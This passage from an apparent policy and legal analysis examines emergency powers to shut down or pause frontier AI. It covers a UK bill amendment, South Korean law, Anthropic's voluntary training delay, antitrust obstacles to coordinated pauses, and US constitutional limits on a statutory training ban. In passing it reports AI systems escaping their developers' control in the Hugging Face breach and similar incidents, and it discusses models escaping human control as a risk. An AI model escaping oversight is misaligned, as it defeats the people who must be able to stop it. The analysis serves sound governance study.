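Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. On June 2, 2026, the Labour MP Alex Sobel told the House of Commons that the country was "helpless to act in an AI emergency," according to Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026). He wanted to add a shutdown power to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, a government bill to protect essential services from attack. ControlAI worked with him on the amendment, and 11 other MPs, including two Conservatives, sponsored it.

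The UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) would allow regulations giving a cabinet minister the power to order the shutdown of a data center or of an AI system running in one. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had caused or contributed to the compromise of an important computer network, and that the compromise posed a catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk here means a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, serious damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

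This trigger works better against misuse than the one in the US Kill Switch Act. It covers both AI that acts on its own and AI that follows a criminal's instructions, and it can apply before anyone has died. But it excludes models that developers are still testing internally, because it applies only to systems available to many people in Britain or to essential services.

The amendment would require data-center operators to install the equipment needed to obey an order, keep a secure line to the minister and hold regular drills. Before restarting, they would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another. Failing to meet these requirements would be a crime.

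The safeguards are less complete. The minister would have to give Parliament reasons within seven days and try to arrange a debate in each house, but the order would not need Parliament's approval and would have no end date. The right to challenge the minister in the High Court, which could cancel a measure or award compensation, covers the minister's power to close premises or turn off systems when an operator breaks the preparation rules. It does not expressly cover the emergency shutdown order. An operator could still seek ordinary judicial review of that order, but would be much less likely to get compensation.

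### Why the government rejected it

The Commons debated Sobel's amendment on June 16, four days after the US order against Anthropic. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, cited that order as evidence that Britain depends on technology that foreign governments can cut off, according to Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). MPs voted on three proposed changes to the bill that day, but not on Sobel's, as Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records. The bill then passed to the House of Lords, where the Liberal Democrat Tim Clement-Jones proposed similar powers, which he called a "vital safety net," according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*.

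In September the UK government rejected the idea of a "kill switch" for dangerous AI. A Cabinet Office spokesperson told the BBC that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models at home would not stop people from developing or misusing them elsewhere. Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026) quotes the BBC report, in which the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo agreed that a British switch would do little against superintelligence built in the United States.

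Some dangerous systems will run in British data centers, and a domestic power to suspend them could make a real difference. A minister in London could not use it to shut down a data center in Virginia, where an attack on British hospitals might well originate, but that limit is a weak reason for not having the power.

On October 19, the government proposed its own change to the bill to help officials learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, leaving the details to later regulations, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, objects that the change would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. The Commons was still voting on changes from the Lords on November 24, as Ayes and Noes'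 *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems)* (2026) shows.

### Emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act

British ministers may already have the legal power that Sobel thinks they lack. Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 allows the government to make temporary regulations during an emergency, which includes an event that threatens serious damage to human welfare through loss of life or disruption of energy, communications or health services. The government can make these regulations only if the emergency has begun or is about to begin, the need for them is urgent, and existing laws are too slow or too weak to meet that need.

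The regulations can do almost anything an act of Parliament can, including requisitioning property and prohibiting specified activities. A ban on operating a particular AI system would plausibly qualify, and a ban on training might too if the training were about to cause the emergency. A general fear of what the next model might do would not be enough.

Parliament has much more control under the 2004 act than under Sobel's amendment, which lets a shutdown continue if Parliament does nothing. Under the act, ministers must put the regulations before Parliament as soon as they reasonably can, and the regulations lapse seven days later unless both houses approve them. Even approved regulations expire after 30 days, though ministers can make new ones.

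No government has tested these powers on anything like AI, and ministers did not use them even during the COVID-19 pandemic, when they relied on public health law and a new act. The 2004 act also does not ensure that a data center can be shut down at any hour. The best argument for Sobel's amendment is therefore its provisions for equipment and drills. Parliament could require those and leave the shutdown order itself to the 2004 act, whose powers are subject to votes and time limits.

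### South Korea's emergency shutdown provision

South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization covers AI along with other data-driven technology. Article 60 lets the science minister publish minimum safety measures for it, including measures for an "emergency shutdown," which means urgently stopping a system or service from outside. The head of any central government agency may request a shutdown when necessary to prevent urgent harm to someone's life or body. The company must comply unless it has a justifiable reason not to.

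Perez groups Article 60 with the EU's stop button and the US Kill Switch Act as examples of lawmakers treating a stop as a technical device. That is slightly unfair to Article 60, which at least specifies who may ask for a shutdown and why. But it does not define a "justifiable reason", so a company could argue about its excuse while the danger continued. The trigger also excludes an AI system that is stealing money or data without physically endangering anyone. The article sets no time limit on a shutdown and no test for restarting.

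A newer Korean law, the AI Basic Act, took effect in January 2026 and lets the science minister order a company to stop or correct a violation. The maximum fine for ignoring the order is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), a negligible amount for a frontier developer.

South Korea used neither law when it halted an AI service in February 2025. Its privacy regulator recommended that DeepSeek suspend its app while the company fixed its handling of personal data, and DeepSeek agreed to stop new downloads. People who already had the app could keep using it, and downloads resumed on April 28 after DeepSeek revised its privacy policy.

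## Pauses by AI companies themselves and the laws they propose

AI companies can also pause without an order or a government request. OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 at the government's request, but Anthropic paused without either in November 2026, while the bills to create a power to order pauses were stalled in Congress. A voluntary pause does not bind the company, but it could give lawmakers some time if the company keeps its word and its rivals don't overtake it.

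### What Anthropic paused and what continued

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay published on November 30, described several voluntary measures. Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Amodei wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, which is how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. No incident had prompted the delay, and he said he might extend it if progress by January was not satisfactory.

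Anthropic had separately paused the general release of new frontier models it had already trained, because its misuse classifiers were not good enough for more capable systems. It had also restricted its own employees' use of one frontier model while testing continued, according to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. The release pause ends when Anthropic decides the classifiers are good enough.

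After training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before using it for research on making later models more capable. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei sees this as a small first step toward a speed limit on AI that improves itself.

Anthropic's customers kept access to its existing models, and its research and development continued during the pretraining delay. Partly for this reason, Lifland (2026) estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the delay will hold back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. But Anthropic did move more than 100 technical staff from frontier development to safety-related projects, according to Rojas (2026) in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

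Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors seemed unworried. Anthropic had gone public on November 19, and Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that its shares rose on the news of the delay. The rise weakens the excuse that shareholders would punish any company that slowed down, though one day's trading doesn't prove that the delay cost Anthropic little.

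Anthropic has given evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access" to its models. They may be able to tell whether the company is keeping some of its commitments, but they cannot order it to do so.

### What became of earlier pledges to stop

Several companies had promised years earlier to stop under certain conditions. In a letter to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta on August 10, 2026, Sanders (2026) quoted three of these pledges:

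- Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its ability to build larger models outran its ability to follow its safety procedures.
- Meta promised in 2025 to stop development if a model reached its "critical risk threshold" and the company could not reduce the risk.
- OpenAI promised the same year to "halt further development" of models that reached a "critical" level of capability until strong safeguards were in place.

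Sanders said that AI had reached a critical threshold and told the companies to "stand by your words." He cited the Hugging Face breach, similar escapes that Anthropic and Meta had reported, and the first use of AI to create new viruses. None of these events automatically triggers the pledges, because each company decides for itself whether its own condition has been met.

Anthropic had already abandoned the pledge that Sanders quoted. Version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in February 2026, dropped the commitment to stop unilaterally. Anthropic reasoned that the world could be less safe if careful developers paused while others continued. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework similarly lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. No general halt followed the letter, and Sanders and Casar announced their superintelligence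 bill less than four weeks later.

The pledges have slightly more legal force than an ordinary corporate promise. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. But a company may change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A pledge to pause is therefore least dependable when a company has strong reasons to abandon it. Companies can also delay without a pledge, as Anthropic did in November after dropping its own.

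### Why rivals cannot simply agree to slow down

Many of the people building AI systems think one company's restraint is not enough. On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Sanders described this as a call for a pause button, but the letter did not ask the signatories' employers to stop immediately.

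In September, Amodei (2026) proposed placing outside evaluators in every frontier company in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, his first essay on the subject. Companies in democratic countries would then jointly limit the pace of progress, and there would be coordination with authoritarian governments where possible. He acknowledged that some coordination between companies would be "legally challenging" without government support.

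AI companies that agree with each other to pause could violate section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, which prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Competitors who agree to limit output usually break the law whatever their motive. Courts judge many other agreements by the "rule of reason," which weighs harm to competition against benefits to competition, so safety is hard to count in an agreement's favor. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the defense because it amounted to arguing that competition itself was harmful. If AI companies agreed to delay better models for safety reasons, their defense could fail on the same grounds.

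Four paying users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini filed a proposed class action, *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*, in federal court in California on September 18. They accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of agreeing to improve their products more slowly, and they seek an injunction and triple damages. They object that the companies chose to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability," but they do not object to a company slowing down on its own, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI face lawsuit claiming AI slowdown harms subscribers* (2026).

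The plaintiffs' evidence consists almost entirely of public statements, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). They treat Amodei's September essay as an offer and Sam Altman's favorable response as an acceptance. They also present Amodei's written statement that certain safety discussions between companies would need a narrow antitrust waiver as proof that he knew the legal risk.

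That is weak evidence of an agreement. Companies that announce similar policies may each have decided independently, and antitrust law generally protects rivals who jointly ask the government for regulation. The subscribers would also have to show that the alleged agreement gave them a worse product. Their best evidence may be a statement by Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google for several weeks. But companies can work together on safety methods without agreeing on the pace of development. No reported ruling had settled these questions by early December.

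Even a weak lawsuit can discourage cooperation. Amodei wants a "race to the top," in which competitors copy one another's safety practices. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman promised in September to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. Copying a rival is lawful, but company lawyers may now worry that publicly promising to match a rival's pause will look like accepting an offer.

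### Waivers and other ways around the antitrust problem

Altman supported federal safety rules but said OpenAI would not wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before starting safety work. His view and Amodei's are compatible if they are talking about different activities. Companies can share a technique for detecting escaped agents at fairly low legal risk, but agreeing that none of them will start a large training run before March is legally much riskier.

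The Trump administration dismissed the companies' request for an exemption as "moat-digging," an attempt to keep out competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360 describes a request for a broad exemption, whereas Amodei's essay had asked for a narrow waiver. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

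Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in November also opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance from the enforcement agencies. The Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) quotes them anonymously. One warns that industries have often used safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Another prefers guidance because agencies can withdraw it more easily than Congress can repeal a law. Several suggest business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. These letters would be of limited help because they do not stop private plaintiffs like the four subscribers from suing.

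Section 708 of the Defense Production Act could offer more protection. It gives companies a defense against antitrust claims when they carry out a voluntary agreement that the government has sponsored for national defense. The government used it during the COVID-19 pandemic to coordinate medical supplies. Using it for an agreement to withhold a product would be unusual, and the attorney general would have to find that no less anticompetitive arrangement could reasonably achieve the agreement's purpose. The current administration seems unlikely to sponsor such an agreement.

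A binding pause would largely remove the problem, because if a statute requires four companies to stop, they can obey it without agreeing among themselves.

### The law Amodei wants

The law Amodei outlined in November would slow or block particular models. He does not want Congress to halt AI development altogether, which he considers "infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he thinks developers can build it safely.

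Companies would have to assess the risks each time they started training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed outside organizations would test the models, and every frontier company would have to host embedded evaluators. Officials could learn about a training run from the risk assessment before the run finished.

The government could block a public release, a training run or a company's internal use of a model if it posed "an unacceptable risk to the public." Amodei, whose company received the June 12 letter, wants a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland supports the power but doubts that officials can avoid disputed judgments, because no one can measure these risks well.

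Amodei's proposed speed limit would bar a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities from helping improve future frontier models for an initial period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend substantially. If a company finished such a model on March 1, 2027, its researchers could not use it to design a successor until April 30 under a 60-day rule, or May 30 under a 90-day rule. Anthropic's current 14-day experiment would end on March 15.

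During the wait, the company could still sell the model if it passed its safety tests, and could keep using older models to work on the successor. The rule would therefore pause one use of a model but allow training to continue. Officials would need to define "significantly greater," or a company could avoid the wait by releasing many small improvements. They would also need evaluators inside the company, because research that makes a model safer often resembles research that makes it more capable.

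### Anthropic's leaked draft bill

Anthropic had been circulating a weaker proposal in Congress, and Politico published the confidential draft on October 16. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

The FRONTIER Act has a similar trigger but would let the Commerce Department stop a model before any court examined the evidence. Under Anthropic's draft, the model would keep running until the government persuaded a judge to stop it. This requirement would protect companies from an unexplained order like the one in June. Judges can issue temporary orders within hours, so the process need not be slow. Getting the evidence would be harder, because the developer usually holds most of it.

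Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. The draft would not have required outside evaluators to have a license and would have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

Amodei's November outline is stronger on all these points. It replaces "imminent catastrophic" with "unacceptable" risk, describes an administrative process for blocking a model, and calls for licensed testers. It would also leave states free to pass stricter laws in most areas. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Amodei about state laws and that companies should remain liable for harm even if they comply with the new rules. But an essay commits Anthropic to very little. The company's lobbyists could still support a bill closer to the October draft, and the bill's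 wording would determine how hard it is to stop a model.

### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who had defended the June order, called the November plan "regulatory capture," according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term means regulation that serves the industry it is supposed to control. Strict rules may protect large companies because they can afford evaluators, lawyers and months of testing more easily than new competitors can.

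Anthropic has an obvious interest in a rule that slows every company equally, because it would help preserve Anthropic's lead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks the company is winning the AI race and questions whether the industry should police itself.

But the waiting period does not fit Sacks's charge very well. It would apply to models significantly more capable than existing ones, so it would restrict the leading developer first and could give rivals time to catch up. Licensing and testing requirements fit the charge better, especially if Congress applied them to small companies with models well behind the frontier. Congress could reduce that danger by limiting the rules to the largest developers and keeping company employees out of the agency's decisions. Rejecting the plan because Anthropic proposed it would leave Anthropic and other AI companies to decide when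 to pause.

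## Constitutional limits on a pause enacted by Congress

If Congress ordered a pause by statute, the president would be carrying out a law, whereas Truman seized the steel mills without authorization from Congress. Clear wording in the statute would answer most objections under the major questions doctrine, but the statute would still have to respect the Constitution's limits on Congress.

A simple model statute would prohibit anyone from carrying out a training run of more than 10^26 operations for 90 days from enactment. An agency could renew the ban for 90 days at a time if it found in writing that such runs still posed a serious risk of mass deaths or of a model escaping human control, and that a narrower restriction would not be enough. Congress has never enacted such a ban, so no court has ruled on one, and judges would have to reason from cases about strip mines, spoiled poultry and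 vacant lots. They could rule differently if the ban had no end date, also barred companies from deploying models, or named one company.

### Power to regulate training

Congress would rely on its power to regulate interstate and foreign commerce. That power covers local activity that, added up across the country, substantially affects interstate commerce. In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), the Supreme Court let Congress prohibit people from growing marijuana at home for their own medical use, because home growing could affect the national market. A frontier training run is a much easier case because developers buy chips across state lines and sell access to the finished model nationwide.

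The Court has refused to extend the commerce power to some noneconomic activity, such as carrying a gun near a school. In 2012 five justices concluded that Congress could not use it to make people buy health insurance. Neither limit would help a developer much in challenging a pause, because training a large model is plainly economic and a pause would forbid an activity, not compel one. A university training a model purely for research would have a slightly better argument, but *Raich* suggests it would lose.

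This point is as close to settled as any in the analysis, and none of the three variations would change it. Selling hosted access is even more clearly commerce than training is. The practical risk is that an American company could move its training run to a rented data center abroad. Courts presume that a federal statute applies only inside the United States unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise, so the drafters should state that the ban covers American companies' training runs abroad.

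### A pause that depends on a later event

Congress could pass the pause before a crisis and have it begin only when the president finds that a specified event has occurred. The Supreme Court upheld this kind of statute in *Field v. Clark* (1892). The Tariff Act of 1890 let goods such as sugar and coffee enter free of duty, but required the president to suspend the exemption for countries that treated American products unfairly. The Court agreed with importers that Congress cannot delegate its legislative power to the president, but found that the act did not do so. Constituting America's *Field v. Clark (1892)* explains that the president had only to declare a fact that triggered the suspension, and did not write the law.

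An older statute is closer to an AI pause. In 1794 Congress let the president keep ships in port "whenever, in his opinion, the public safety shall so require." The president could use this power only while Congress was not in session, and any embargo ended 15 days after Congress met again.

An open-ended pause might last until Congress passes a comprehensive safety law. As with S. 4214, that condition would not bind a later Congress, because the Supreme Court has accepted since *Fletcher v. Peck* (1810) that one legislature cannot limit the powers of the next. Under the same rule, Congress can always vote to extend a 90-day ban, so developers have no guarantee that it will end after 90 days.

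Congress could not give either chamber the power to end a pause alone, though some lawmakers might want that power in case a pause went on too long. In *Immigration and Naturalization Service v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a clause in the immigration statute that the House had used to overrule immigration officials. The officials had suspended the deportation of Jagdish Chadha, who had overstayed a student visa. Congress can take this kind of legislative action only by passing a measure through both chambers and presenting it to the president. The Constitution lets one chamber act alone in just four situations: the House impeaches officials, and the Senate tries them, confirms appointments and approves treaties. Conner's idea of letting Congress overrule a president's pause would therefore need a joint resolution, which the president could veto.

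A one-chamber veto could also backfire. According to Ballotpedia's *Immigration and Naturalization Service (INS) v. Chadha*, the Court struck down the veto but left the rest of the statute in force. If a court did the same to an AI law, the agency would keep its power to renew the pause, and Congress would lose the check it had attached to that power. The drafters could prevent this by providing that the renewal power ends if a court strikes down the veto.

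Congress could also give each chamber a lawful way to end the pause. The statute could, for example, let the agency renew the pause twice and require a new law for any further extension. Either chamber could then let the pause expire by declining to pass that law.

### How much Congress can leave to an agency

The agency's power to renew the ban raises the question of how much policy Congress may leave to officials. Since 1928 the Supreme Court has required Congress to give officials an "intelligible principle" to follow. The test is lenient. A Harvard Law Review comment, *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), notes that the Court has struck down statutes for excessive delegation only twice, both times in 1935.

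One of those cases, *Panama Refining Co. v. Ryan*, involved a power to halt business activity. Congress had let the president ban interstate shipments of oil produced beyond state quotas, without specifying when he should do so or requiring him to make any findings first. An AI statute that let an agency renew a training ban whenever it chose would have the same gap. The model statute avoids this by identifying the danger and requiring written findings.

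The Supreme Court applied the test again in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Congress had told the Federal Communications Commission to collect "sufficient" contributions from telecommunications companies to subsidize service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. The challengers argued that Congress had to set a numerical limit on the money. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for a majority of six, rejected this argument. She asked whether Congress had made clear the general policy and the boundaries of the agency's power, and whether courts and the public could tell if the agency had followed the law. She added that Congress must give more guidance when an agency's action will affect the entire national economy.

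A ban on frontier training could have that kind of effect, so the drafters should not rely on a vague phrase such as "the public interest." The model statute should pass constitutional review because its findings state the policy, its computing threshold and 90-day periods set boundaries, and a judge can check whether the agency seriously considered a narrower restriction.

Justice Neil Gorsuch dissented with Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito, mainly because he regarded the contributions as taxes, whose rates Congress must set. A pause raises no money, so that objection would not apply directly, but the three would probably examine any broad delegation more closely. Notice & Comment, the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, concludes that the Court is losing interest in reviving strict limits on delegation. It suggests that the major questions doctrine and the end of judicial deference to agencies'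 readings of statutes have already addressed the majority's concerns.

Kavanaugh joined the majority but also wrote separately. He thinks Congress can delegate more freely in national security and foreign policy, but he is wary of giving policymaking power to independent agencies, whose heads the president cannot remove at will. One solution he suggested is to require those agencies to get Congress's approval for their rules. Giving the renewal power to a cabinet secretary would therefore be safer than giving it to a new independent commission.

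If Congress imposed an open-ended pause itself, the delegation question would be who could lift it and on what grounds. A ban on deployment would affect many more businesses, so Congress would need to give more guidance, such as whether hospitals could keep using a model. Naming one company would reduce the agency's discretion, making the delegation easier to defend, but it would create other problems.

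### When the government must hold a hearing

The Fifth Amendment bars the federal government from depriving anyone of liberty or property without due process, which usually means notice and a chance to be heard. A developer would have no right to an individual hearing before the ban's initial 90 days began. The Supreme Court held in *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915) that people affected by a general rule are protected by their influence over those who make it. The same reasoning would usually cover a renewal that applied to every developer. A company would have a much stronger claim to a hearing if the agency decided facts about that company alone, such as whether its training run had passed 10^26 operations.

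The government can sometimes act before holding a hearing. In *North American Cold Storage Co. v. Chicago* (1908), city health officials decided that 47 barrels of poultry in a warehouse had gone bad and ordered the company to hand them over for destruction. The Supreme Court held that the city did not have to hold a hearing first, because the owner could sue afterward and recover damages if the food had been sound. A pause is less drastic than destroying the poultry, since the developer keeps its saved weights and can resume the training run.

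*Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981) is an even closer match. Congress had passed a strip-mining law with interim standards that applied while permanent programs were being prepared. Federal officials had to order an immediate halt to mining that violated the law and endangered the public or threatened serious environmental harm. The Court allowed these orders without a prior hearing. An operator could ask for temporary relief, get an answer within five days, and then go to court.

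The FRONTIER Act would give developers less protection, because they could not challenge the evidence behind a provisional order in court. The department's own hearing may be enough, but *Hodel* does not settle the point.

Courts decide how much process is due by weighing three things from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a case about disability benefits:

- how much the decision harms the person or company
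- how likely the existing procedure is to produce a mistake, and how much another safeguard would help
- what the government needs, including the cost and delay of more procedure

Under this test, a pause triggered by a computing threshold has an advantage over one triggered by a judgment about danger, because a hearing beforehand would prevent few mistakes. Engineers can calculate the number of operations from records of the hardware and the length of the training run. Deciding whether a particular model could escape human control is much more uncertain, and the developer may have evidence the agency lacks. If the agency must act before hearing that evidence, it should hold a hearing within days.

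Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think a licensing system carries little due process risk, but advise lawmakers to specify when a developer becomes entitled to proceed with a model. They also see little legal risk from the argument that a restriction is simply unfair to business. Since the 1930s, courts have upheld ordinary economic regulation if it is rationally related to a legitimate purpose.

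A longer pause would strengthen a developer's claim to a hearing, because its losses would grow and the emergency would do less to justify delaying the hearing. A ban on deployment would also hurt customers, but they would probably have no right to a hearing. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), the Court held that residents had no right to a hearing before the government cut off funding to their nursing home, because the harm to them was indirect.

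Developers would still need a way to get a ruling before each 90-day period ended. The June export order ended before any court decided whether it was legal. *Consumers' Research* makes that outcome less likely for a renewable pause. The Supreme Court decided the case even though the payment rate at issue had expired, because three months was too short for full court review and the challengers could expect to face the same kind of charge again. A developer that reasonably expected another ban could use that exception to continue its lawsuit after the first 90 days. The ruling would apply to later bans but would not restore the months the developer had lost.

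### Whether the government would owe compensation

The Fifth Amendment also requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. If the government took possession of a data center, it would owe compensation even if it later returned the center. A pause leaves the owner in possession and restricts only what the owner may do, so courts apply a more flexible test.

The leading case on temporary restrictions concerned Lake Tahoe, on the border of California and Nevada, where runoff from construction was clouding the water. A regional agency banned construction on the most sensitive land while it prepared a permanent plan. It missed its deadline and adopted a second moratorium, blocking construction on much of that land for 32 months in total. The owners argued that any ban on all economic use of land requires compensation, however short the ban is.

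The Supreme Court's *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council, Inc. v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002) rejected, six to three, a rule that would have automatically required governments to compensate landowners for temporary bans on development. Justice John Paul Stevens reasoned that a temporary ban does not make land worthless, because its value recovers when the ban ends. He added that compensating every owner for every delay would push officials to rush their plans or abandon moratoriums, and owners would then hurry to build before the new rules arrived. Chief Justice William Rehnquist, in dissent, counted almost six years of lost use, including time under a later court injunction. He compared the moratorium to the leases the government paid for when it needed land during World War II.

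Under Stevens's opinion, a temporary restriction can still be a taking. To decide whether it is, a court must weigh the factors from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978), in which the city blocked an office tower above Grand Central Terminal. The factors are the economic harm to the owner, the owner's reasonable expectations when it invested, and the character of the government's action.

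AI developers would have a better argument about economic harm than the Tahoe landowners had. The trial court heard that people there held lots for an average of 25 years before building a house. AI chips become outdated much faster, and a model that would lead the market in March may be ordinary by December. If a chip has a useful life of five years, a 90-day ban would take up about 5 percent of it and a 32-month ban more than half.

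The loss would still be much smaller than those percentages suggest, because the model statute bans only the largest training runs, and a company could use the same chips to serve customers or train smaller models. Its expectations would also carry less weight because legislators and even developers have been proposing such limits for years. The ban would apply to everyone above the threshold and aim to prevent harm, both of which favor the government. In an earlier case, the Court suggested that a safety regulation might not require compensation even if it temporarily barred all use of property.

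The initial ban would therefore very likely survive, and so would a few renewals. Stevens suggested that courts might view a moratorium of more than a year with "special skepticism." The initial ban and three renewals would last 360 days, so a fourth renewal would take the pause past a year. An agency that wanted to continue that long should be able to show progress on permanent rules as well as continuing danger. An open-ended pause would be more vulnerable because a court could not assume that the property would soon regain its value.

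A ban on deployment would cost developers far more, since it would cut off their current income. It would also strengthen a named company's claim that the government was making it bear a public burden alone. But the usual remedy for a taking is money, so a developer that won this argument could make the pause expensive for taxpayers but would be unlikely to get a court order ending it.

### Is training a model protected speech?

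The First Amendment raises the most uncertain questions. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect the algorithms used in training, because engineers write them and discuss them with one another. They doubt that courts would protect weights, which instruct a machine and which people cannot read as a message. They expect courts to protect a model's output as the amplified speech of the person using it. When they wrote in September 2025, the Supreme Court had not decided whether software or a model's output is speech.

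Mark and Scher's view of the weights draws on *Bernstein v. United States Department of State*, in which a mathematician challenged export controls on his encryption program. A federal appeals court ruled in 1999 that source code was protected speech. The judges left open whether object code, the version a computer runs, was also protected, though Mark and Scher read the opinion as denying it protection. The court later withdrew the opinion for a rehearing that never produced a decision, so it provides an argument but not binding precedent.

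The government would argue that the model statute prohibits an industrial process. A developer could still publish its code, explain its methods and argue against the ban. The Supreme Court took a similar approach in *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), when it allowed New York to close an adult bookstore because of prostitution on the premises. The closure stopped the sale of books, but the state was regulating conduct unrelated to the books.

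Developers would answer that training creates a product whose purpose is to communicate, and that choosing the text a model learns from and shaping how it answers resemble the editorial choices that the Court protects. They could also cite *Minneapolis Star & Tribune Co. v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), in which the Court struck down a tax on ink and paper. The tax exempted the first $100,000 of supplies a publisher used each year, so only a few large newspapers paid it. A limit on computation would likewise restrict a raw material of expression and affect only a few large companies.

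The government has the better argument if the ban covers only training, because the threshold concerns the scale of a physical process and leaves every existing model available. A ban on deployment would be harder to defend, because millions of people use these models to write and find information, and the First Amendment protects receiving speech as well as producing it. In May 2025, however, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold, at an early stage of a lawsuit against Character Technologies, that its chatbot's output was speech.

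Mark and Scher warn that if AI is protected as speech, an outright moratorium could come close to a prior restraint, an order that forbids speech before it happens and courts almost never allow. They think a licensing system would be legally safer if it had clear standards, quick decisions and court review, and required the government to justify each refusal. Their warning applies much more to a ban on releasing models or publishing research than to a ban on training. The model statute should not restrict research papers, because doing so would make the whole law harder to defend.

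### What the TikTok ruling adds

A 2024 law made it illegal to distribute, maintain or update TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese parent, ByteDance, gave up control. In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld the law as applied to TikTok, and no justice dissented from the result. The Court assumed without deciding that the First Amendment applied, so it left open when a law about something other than speech burdens speakers enough to need special justification. A training ban would raise that question.

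The Court then asked whether the law targeted the content of speech. A law that does must pass strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling government interest and narrow tailoring. The justices applied intermediate scrutiny instead, because the government wanted to stop China from collecting data on 170 million American users, whatever videos they watched. Intermediate scrutiny requires an important government interest and a law that does not burden substantially more speech than necessary.

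A computing threshold also applies regardless of content, and a developer could not avoid it by changing its model's output. But Congress's reasons for the ban would matter. Preventing a model from escaping its developer's control or attacking a power grid has little to do with any message. If the aim were to prevent a model from spreading propaganda, a court would probably apply strict scrutiny because that aim concerns content. Preventing a model from giving instructions for making a biological weapon falls in between. The Supreme Court has upheld a limit on speech that helped terrorist groups without requiring the government to prove that an attack was imminent, so a ban based on the danger of weapons instructions might survive even strict scrutiny.

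The ruling helps Congress most on evidence. TikTok argued that China was unlikely to demand the data, but the Court deferred to Congress's prediction because lawmakers sometimes have to act before complete proof is available. Congress would be making similar predictions about AI risks. The Court also accepted a remedy that was not the mildest possible, partly because TikTok could keep operating if ByteDance sold it. An open-ended AI pause with no achievable condition for ending it would lack that advantage.

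But an emergency pause would differ from the ByteDance law in important ways. Congress was responding to a foreign adversary, and the government had spent years negotiating with ByteDance before it chose a ban. Gorsuch relied on those negotiations when he agreed that the law was properly tailored. An emergency pause would have no such history, so Congress should record why testing, reporting or a limit on particular uses would not be enough. It should also publish its best evidence, because the justices decided the case without the classified material the government had submitted.

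The Court emphasized that its ruling was narrow and that a law targeting any other speaker would need separate analysis. It ruled only 32 days after TikTok's request, which suggests that a challenge to a 90-day pause could be decided before the pause ends, although in TikTok's case a lower court had already ruled.

### Naming one company

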